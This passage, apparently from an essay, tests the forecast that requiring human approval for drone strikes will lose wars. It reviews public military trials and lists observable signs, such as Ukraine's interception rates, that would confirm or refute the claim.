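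None of the best-known public tests isolates the effect of human approval. DARPA's simulated dogfights replaced the whole pilot, and the Air Force's DASH experiments compared people and software at planning. The Army's Project Convergence sped up every step before human approval but kept the approval itself. Ukraine's comparison of manual and automatic final guidance comes from real combat, but it changed only who steered, not who chose the target. The "Terminator" test did remove the human choice of target, but it had no human pilots for comparison. Militaries may have run better tests without publishing them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a planned battery of 64 interceptor drones would need people only at the last step. It would be well suited to a better test because its crew could run it with and without that step.

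### What the forecast should lead us to see first

Kendall could answer that he was predicting a future war, and that past wars can't refute a prediction. He would be right about Ukraine. Scharre says militaries never really know what will work until they fight. AI is improving quickly, so the absence of large swarms in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030.

But the same reply would protect any forecast, including the opposite one. If the claim is about speed, some effects should appear well before an army loses a war for keeping its people in the loop, probably in roughly this order:

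1. Crews fail to stop attackers that were within range while they still had ammunition, because approval came too late. Engagement records would show this.
2. Units that leave their defences in automatic mode stop more attackers than similar units that approve fire at each group, without hitting more friendly aircraft.
3. Armies stop requiring approval even for drones with an unjammable link and a pilot available.
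4. The more automated side wins battles against an enemy with similar numbers and supplies.

The obvious place to look for the first two signs is Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones. Its success rate against them rose from 55 to 80 percent in about ten weeks, and the public figures don't explain how. If Ukraine let interceptors launch and attack without human approval, that would be the best evidence so far for Kendall's view, but if it used faster interceptors and more of them, that would be evidence for the importance of production. On the third sign, the National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones is evidence against Kendall's view for now, at least for short-range attacks.
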